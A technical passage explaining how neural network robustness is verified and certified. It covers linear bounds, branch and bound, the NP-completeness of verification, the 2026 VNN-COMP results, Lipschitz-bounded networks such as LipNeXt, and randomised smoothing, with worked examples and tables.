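The verifier can then look for a better slope. For a general α, the bound is (α − 0.625)x₁ + (α + 0.625)x₂ + 0.2625. A slope of 0 gives −1.3 again. The best slope is 0.625, which eliminates the x₁ term and raises the bound to about −0.36. In a large network, many ReLUs have a slope to choose, and a verifier can adjust all the slopes by following the gradient, as training does with weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes it weaker.

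Zonotopes also account for shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes them as sets of quantities that depend linearly on the same unknowns, where each unknown lies between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + e₂. The difference between the two ReLUs' inputs is 1 + 2e₂, which lies between −1 and 3, whereas interval arithmetic would give −3 to 5. The ReLUs still need an approximation, usually a pair of parallel lines above and below each one, which here gives a bound of −0.49.

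### Splitting the set

None of these bounds is positive, so the verifier splits the square into two parts according to the sign of x₁ − x₂.

Where x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, the second ReLU outputs 0. The margin is then ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.2, which is at least 1.2. Where x₁ − x₂ is positive, the second ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂ itself and needs no approximation. With α = 1 for the first ReLU,

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.2 = 2x₂ + 1.2 ≥ 0.2.

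Every point of the square is in one of the two parts, so m is at least 0.2 everywhere and the answer never changes. No higher bound is possible, because m equals 0.2 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −0.5.

The choice of split matters. If the verifier had split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ instead, the bound for the positive part would still have been −0.36, and it would have needed a second split. The general procedure, known as branch and bound, is:

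1. Run an attack. If it finds an input with a negative margin, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If it is positive, report that the property holds.
3. Otherwise, split the set in two, either by the sign of one ReLU's input or by halving the range of one of the network's inputs.
4. Repeat for each part until every part has a positive bound, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

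Splitting on ReLUs must eventually give an answer. Once the signs of all the ReLUs' inputs are known, the network is linear on that part of the set, and linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the exact minimum. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

In practice, most combinations never occur. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is stable and needs neither an approximation nor a split. In the example, a limit of 0.2 instead of 1 would make both ReLUs stable. The margin would then be exactly 2x₂ + 1.2, which is at least 1.8.

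Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested a verifier that splits only when it has to. They ran it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. After it had split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled the rest. Proof time still rose steeply with the size of the set. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for 0.1.

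Verifiers have become much faster since then, partly because of faster hardware. Katz and colleagues needed a total of four and a half days and 1.5 million splits to prove one rule for 41 of the networks, and their program ran out of time on the other four. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of rule and network in this collection, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

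The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, which makes verification harder without changing the learned function.

### The mixed-integer alternative

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write out the translation. Each ReLU gets a switch z that must be 0 or 1. For the second ReLU in the example, with output y and an extra variable s, the conditions are

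y − s = x₁ − x₂, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ 2.5(1 − z), s ≤ 1.5z.

If z is 0, then s must be 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, so the ReLU is on. If z is 1, then y must be 0 and the ReLU is off. The numbers 2.5 and 1.5 come from the interval bounds. With similar conditions for the first ReLU, a mixed-integer optimiser can minimise m directly, and it finds a minimum of 0.2.

The optimiser also uses branch and bound internally. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the conditions into the linear relaxation and gives −0.36 again. It then fixes switches at 0 or 1, one at a time. Tighter starting ranges make this faster, so α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes bounds first. It uses a mixed-integer optimiser only for smaller networks.

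### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. A program that answered "proved" to every question would be complete but unsound, and therefore useless. Interval arithmetic on its own is sound but incomplete, since it could not prove the true statement that m is positive. Branch and bound on ReLU signs is both sound and complete if its bounds are valid.

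SobolBox, another program in the competition, uses an unsound method that can look like a verifier. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. The organisers credited 204 of these reports as correct, although none was a proof. Its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

A sound verifier returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose or its time runs out. An "unknown" result is not evidence of an adversarial example. In the example, the bound of −0.55 corresponded to x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.5, where the actual margin is 0.7. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that approximate methods "can make stupid mistakes", though they work well in practice.

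An assessor should count an input with an unknown result as uncertified and report how many there were. These inputs make up the gap between the certified accuracy and the upper limit on the true robust accuracy. To narrow the gap, the assessor can allow more time, try another verifier, run a stronger attack or check a smaller set of changes.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets other given linear conditions, such as a negative margin. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all cases of an NP-complete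 problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r).

The result is 0 if p and r are false and q is true, and 1 in every other case. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true, so an input that reaches that total solves the puzzle.

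The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, although the network accepts anything in between. The condition ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) = 0.1 enforces this, because 0 and 1 are its only solutions in that range. The original proof allowed any total from 0 to 0.1, so it also admitted values such as x = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired this step and one other, and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete. They also showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make it hard. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a verifier can try every combination of signs.

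The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved all of them within the time limit. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the theorem how long a given proof will take.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

Developers can make verification easier by including the bounds in training. In interval-bound training, the program computes the worst margins that interval arithmetic allows for each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training reduces a lower bound.

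The drawback is that the network must satisfy a bound that is often much too pessimistic. In the small example, changing the constant from 1.2 to 2.6 would raise the interval bound to 0.1 and make the proof trivial, but it would also favour the original class on every input, including those that belong to the other class. Newer methods therefore combine the loss from interval bounds with the loss from attacks.

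Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
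| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved greatly reduces its accuracy. At the limit of 8/255, the certified network is right on only 57 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The best adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard is right on 93.6 per cent of them, and on 75.28 per cent under attack at the same limit. The 75.28 per cent is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas the certified network's 35.49 per cent is a lower bound. Unfinished proofs explain little of this gap, because the certified network's robust accuracy would be only 36.83 per cent even if every image whose proof timed out were robust. The adversarially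 trained network may well be more robust, but its developers cannot prove that it is.

Timeouts can affect comparisons between networks, as they do for the two at 2/255. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent, and the wide network's anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, so either could be more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 images timed out, using nearly 35 days of computation without producing an answer.

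In theory, developers might not have to give up so much accuracy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* discusses a theorem that every robust network has a close substitute that interval arithmetic can prove robust. But the number of steps needed to build the substitute probably grows exponentially, so the theorem does not give developers a practical method.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, runs competing verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven programs on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

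A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers then scale the points so that the best program on each benchmark scores 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. The table includes the top five programs and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth.

| Program | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
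|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the problems. It solved every problem in 13 of the benchmarks, and 77 of the 209 that it left unsolved came from a single benchmark of small vision transformers. Vibecheck came second, although its developers had built it in only two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

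SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, without any splitting. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. The difference roughly indicates how much splitting contributes, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

The penalty for a wrong result is large enough to cancel many correct ones. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 problems correctly but got 86 wrong, and scored zero. Some results were counted as wrong because the counterexample was missing or invalid. A bug of this kind gave Agate, which came last, 955 wrong results.

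False proofs are harder to catch because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. A zero in the last column therefore means only that nobody found a mistake. One benchmark addresses this by including counterexamples that ordinary attacks are likely to miss. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for 7. The organisers want programs to eventually output proofs that a separate checker can confirm. Rounding causes further difficulties, since most of these programs use methods that assume exact arithmetic but run on computers that round.

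The scores may also be higher than a new user would get. Developers could tune their programs to the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of them. But several benchmarks leave out problems that are easy to prove, so the share of problems solved does not estimate the share of ordinary images a verifier could certify.

### Large networks and small transformers

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. The 18 problems for VGG-16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. Eighteen problems are far too few to estimate how often VGG-16 is robust. A large network can also be easy to verify if the changes are small enough to leave most of its ReLUs stable.

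The two vision transformers were much harder to verify, although VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger one. The transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task was to prove that the answer stays the same when each colour value may shift by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. Its developers, who also proposed this benchmark, had excluded images that a simple bound could certify and images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example.

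ACT, a program that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. These may be correct, but the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof because it contains few images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks. An assessor should not rely on its 77 additional proofs without an independent check.

Transformers are hard to verify because of attention, the part of the network that decides how much each piece of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, and linear functions approximate products poorly. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, any linear lower bound on their product is −1 or less when both are 0, where the true product is 0. Such errors add up over many products and layers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) develops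 adjustable linear bounds for these products, an idea similar to the adjustable slopes for ReLUs.

Memory also limits verification, because a verifier has to store bounds as well as the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work across several graphics processors, using methods developed for training large models.

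### Proving other rules

The same procedure can prove any property that amounts to a quantity staying positive over a set of inputs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. It asked for proofs of three kinds of rule:

- Robustness: the estimate changes only a little when between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent.
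- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. For example, a rise in a reading that indicates damage should not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then: if the readings are within certain ranges, the estimate is within a certain range too.

To check an if-then rule with a lower limit of 50 hours, for instance, the verifier replaces the margin with the estimate minus 50 and looks for a positive lower bound. Seven programs solved all 62 problems. They proved 45 and found counterexamples for the other 17, so the networks break more than a quarter of the rules.

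Rules like these can establish that an answer is right, which a robustness certificate cannot do. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. The proof covers a whole region of possible encounters and needs no labelled examples. The researchers also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. But people have to write such rules. Engineers can describe "directly ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write the rules for most image classifiers, because no one has a formula for "contains a dog" in terms of pixels.

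A robustness proof also covers only the inputs close to one particular input. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a global version, in which any two inputs that are close together must produce similar scores, but succeeded only on small networks. The global version requires the verifier to analyse two copies of the network at once and consider every possible input.

### Language models

Proofs of this kind are a long way off for current language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and observe its output would have to try every sequence in the worst case. Verification needs a set with a simpler structure, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern, and a way to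 reason about that structure without listing the texts.

Some researchers verify a small network that works alongside a language model. One of the competition's benchmarks uses classifiers with a single layer of 128 ReLUs, which could screen a chatbot user's questions, such as whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The developers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't. The two leading programs solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

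The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the counterexamples may never occur. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and reports certificates that the most likely next token stays the same under tiny numerical changes, for 40 per cent of 50 samples at a size of 0.002. The method multiplies its estimate of the approximation error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent, but an attack changed the predicted token in two cases that the method had certified at smaller sizes. After the factor was raised to 2, no failures appeared in 450 tests. This is good experimental evidence, but a safety factor chosen after seeing the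 failures is not a proof.

*BEAVER* (2025) gives sound bounds on a different quantity, the probability that a model's reply to one prompt follows a given rule. The program builds a tree of possible replies and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose finished replies with a total probability of 60 per cent follow the rule, those with 10 per cent break it, and the remaining 30 per cent are unfinished. Then the probability of following the rule is between 60 and 90 per cent. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops, but they apply only to that prompt, and a small change in its wording requires a new calculation.

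Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need an exact rule to check. A program can easily test whether a reply contains a forbidden word, but no one has defined honesty or harmfulness in terms of the model's output scores, so a verifier cannot yet check for either.

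## Obtaining a guarantee with every prediction

A verifier needs a separate run for every input, and a run can take many minutes and still end without an answer. That is too slow for a system that must act on each image as it arrives. Two other methods produce a certificate with each prediction. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit in advance how much any change in the input can alter the scores. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for them. Both methods usually measure changes by their ℓ2 size, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

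A certificate for an image is useful even when someone may have altered the image before the system received it. If the certificate's radius is 1 and the alteration has an ℓ2 size below 1, the original image lies within the radius and would have received the same answer. If the radius is too small, the system can decline to answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate.

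### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If F(x) is the list of scores for input x, then

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

Suppose L is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 1.7, a margin of 1.4. The answer can change only if the two scores meet. The smallest change that makes them meet lowers the higher score by 0.7 and raises the other by 0.7, and its ℓ2 size is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. Because L is 1, the input has to change by at least as much as the scores do. No change smaller than 0.99 can therefore alter the answer. In general,

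radius = margin / (L√2).

The other classes have lower scores, so they would need an even larger change. One run of the network gives the scores, and computing the certificate then takes one subtraction and one division.

A large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known. Doubling every score doubles the margin, but it also doubles L, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary ResNet-56 classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Since the margin can fall by at most L√2 per unit of distance, this network's L must be at least 100.

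### Layers that preserve lengths

Nobody can compute the exact L of a large network, but multiplying the constants of all its layers gives a simple upper bound. If one layer magnifies differences by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. The constant of a layer of weighted sums is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

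For ordinary networks the product is far too large. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 2, the product is over a million, and a margin of 1.4 gives a radius of about one millionth. The network's true constant may be much smaller, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave both numbers unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the two constants is 100.

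Dividing the weights of both layers by 10 would bring the product down to 1, but the pair would then shrink every difference by a factor of 100, and the margin would shrink too. Orthogonal layers avoid this because an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so all its singular values are 1. When a network multiplies any number of these matrices together, the product of their constants is 1, which is also the true value, and differences between inputs do not shrink.

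Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep layers orthogonal during training:

- The developers add a penalty to the loss that grows as the matrices move away from orthogonality. This only keeps them close to orthogonal, so it sets no strict limit on L.
- A formula turns freely chosen numbers into an orthogonal matrix. The limit is strict, but the program has to apply the formula to every layer at every step of training.
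- The training procedure moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices. This also gives a strict limit, but nobody has yet found a way to apply it directly to convolutions, the layers in image networks that use the same small grid of weights at every position.

Even with a limit on L, ordinary training may leave a network with margins so small that its certificates are correct but close to zero. Developers therefore use a loss that penalises any training image whose margin is below L√2 times the radius they want. For L = 1 and a radius of 1, the target margin is about 1.41.

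Standard attention, which transformers rely on, has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. The function x² is a simple example. Raising x by 0.1 changes x² by 0.21 if x is 1, and by about 20 if x is 100, so no single factor bounds the change for every x. Pixel values have a limited range, so some constant exists for images, but it may be too large to be useful. Researchers have replaced the products in attention with distances between the inputs, which gives a constant, though it gets larger as the input gets longer. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no Lipschitz-bounded transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

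### LipNeXt

Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with 1 and 2 billion. The network stores a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the image, and each of its blocks works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix.
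3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal shares going up, down, left and right.
4. Undo the first matrix, multiply by another orthogonal matrix and add a constant.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the results.

None of these steps can magnify a difference. The shifts replace convolutions and let neighbouring positions influence each other. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution of a single channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, with or without a change of sign. When they removed the shifts from a smaller version of the network, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent. The absolute value replaces the ReLU, which would erase the difference between any two negative numbers.

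To keep the matrices orthogonal, the training procedure moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. The exact update needs a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because each step is small, Hu and colleagues usually replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series. Small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

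The next table gives results on ImageNet. The smaller radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Weights | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
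| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8 points. At radius 0.14, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has less than a twentieth as many weights but was trained on extra images from a generative model. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion weights added about one point at either radius, so size alone seems unlikely to bring it close to ordinary classifiers soon. A version with 512 million weights did much better on CIFAR-10, where the training set included generated images. It classified 92.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent at radius 0.14 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42.

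### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose weights nobody can see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier g on top of a base classifier f. For an image x, g answers with the class that f gives most often when each value of x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The exact probabilities are out of reach for a neural network, so the program estimates them:

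1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit p on the class's true probability from the count, with a 0.001 probability of error. This uses the binomial distribution, as the held-out bound does.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

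Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The program needs fresh copies in step 2 because it used the first 100 to choose the class. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f gives the chosen class on 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower limit p is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would suffer most from a change δ. They consider every possible f that gives class A with probability p on noisy copies of x. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Copies far out in the direction of δ become more likely, and copies far out on the opposite side become less likely. The worst f therefore answers A up to some cutoff along the direction of δ and another class beyond it. For A to have probability p before the move, the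 cutoff must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The move brings the centre of the cloud closer to the cutoff by ‖δ‖₂, so the probability of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other f gives A at least this probability, so the radius is valid for all of them. In the example, a change of size 1 can lower the winning class's probability from 99 per cent to 63 per cent at worst. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

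Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the winning class's probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, this value starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it stays above 0, and the probability stays above 1/2, up to a distance of 1.16.

### The limits of sampling and noise

The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. If f gives the same class on all 100,000 copies, the rule for clean trials gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is at most 1.91. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same class, whose true radius is unlimited. A million copies would raise the limit only to 2.17.

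Increasing σ raises the ceiling in proportion, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each colour value by more than 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such images, so their certificates are small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes training require more computation and can lower accuracy on clean images.

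Another solution is to remove the noise before classifying the picture. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) describes placing a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. The proof still holds because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. However, the denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and passes on a distorted picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reduce this problem by searching for noise that makes the denoiser produce misleading pictures and training the classifier on those pictures.

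Several other methods build on the same idea. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) retrains about 1 per cent of the classifier's weights, using only denoised images that still seem to show the right object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise in many steps that adapt to the image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to handle noise and classify in one pass. The network's certified accuracy on ImageNet was on average 5.3 points higher than the 2022 method's, with 85 times less computation.

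### Accuracy and cost

Hedayatnia and colleagues report some of the highest ImageNet figures for smoothing. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius to 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and to 3.2 with σ = 1. The table compares their results with those of the larger LipNeXt.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
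| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 79% | 56% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 2 | 68% | 40% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 3 | 68% | 29% |

A certificate for radius 0.5 also covers every smaller change, so the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 is at least 74 per cent, against 41.2 for LipNeXt. The smoothing results come from only 100 test images, so the 95 per cent interval for the figure at radius 1 is roughly 54 to 73 per cent. Even 54 per cent is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4. Part of the advantage may come from the smoothed classifier's components, a pretrained classifier and a pretrained denoiser of 552 million weights. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37 per cent at radius 1 with a ResNet-50 and no denoiser.

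Smoothing needs far more computation than LipNeXt, which runs once per image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 copies, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Lei and colleagues report that one diffusion-based method took up to 52 minutes for a single image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents Lipschitz-bounded networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel and produce certificates about 600 times faster than smoothing. A street scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes less than a tenth of a second.

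Some researchers reduce the computation that smoothing needs by weakening the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a quick check on one noisy copy. They use unlabelled images to set how strict the check is, so that on average it accepts at most 5 per cent of all future inputs when an alteration has changed their answer. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, the quick check accepted 56 per cent of images and full smoothing 70 per cent. The quick method needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the class, while full smoothing needed 2,000. But the 5 per cent limit is an average over typical inputs, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter could concentrate on those that the check wrongly accepts.

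Lin and colleagues avoid most of the noisy runs by treating the network as approximately linear around the image, and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, they draw their samples from the approximation rather than the network, so the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation.

### Certainty, and which classifier has the certificate

Smoothing certificates have a small probability of being false. With an error probability of 0.001, certifying 50,000 images could produce around 50 false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that a lower error probability requires many more copies. However, with 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the highest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. The error probability also applies only to a single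 attempt per image. Anyone who repeats the procedure with new noise and keeps the largest radius has to correct for the number of attempts, as developers do when they choose the best of several held-out scores.

A Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, so it has no such error probability. It does require a correct upper bound on L and, like most proofs about networks, assumes exact arithmetic.

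The smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g and not to f, so a developer who deploys f alone has no guarantee, and f may be as easy to fool as before. The deployed program also cannot compute g exactly. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues suggest a quicker vote that either returns g's answer or abstains, again with a small probability of error. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12 per cent of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker can exploit abstentions by moving an image to a point just inside the certified radius where the vote is almost tied. The certificate rules out a change in g's answer there, but the program may well abstain.

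In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the certificate applies to the network itself. But developers have to design and train the network for this purpose, so the method does not work for an ordinary network already in use.

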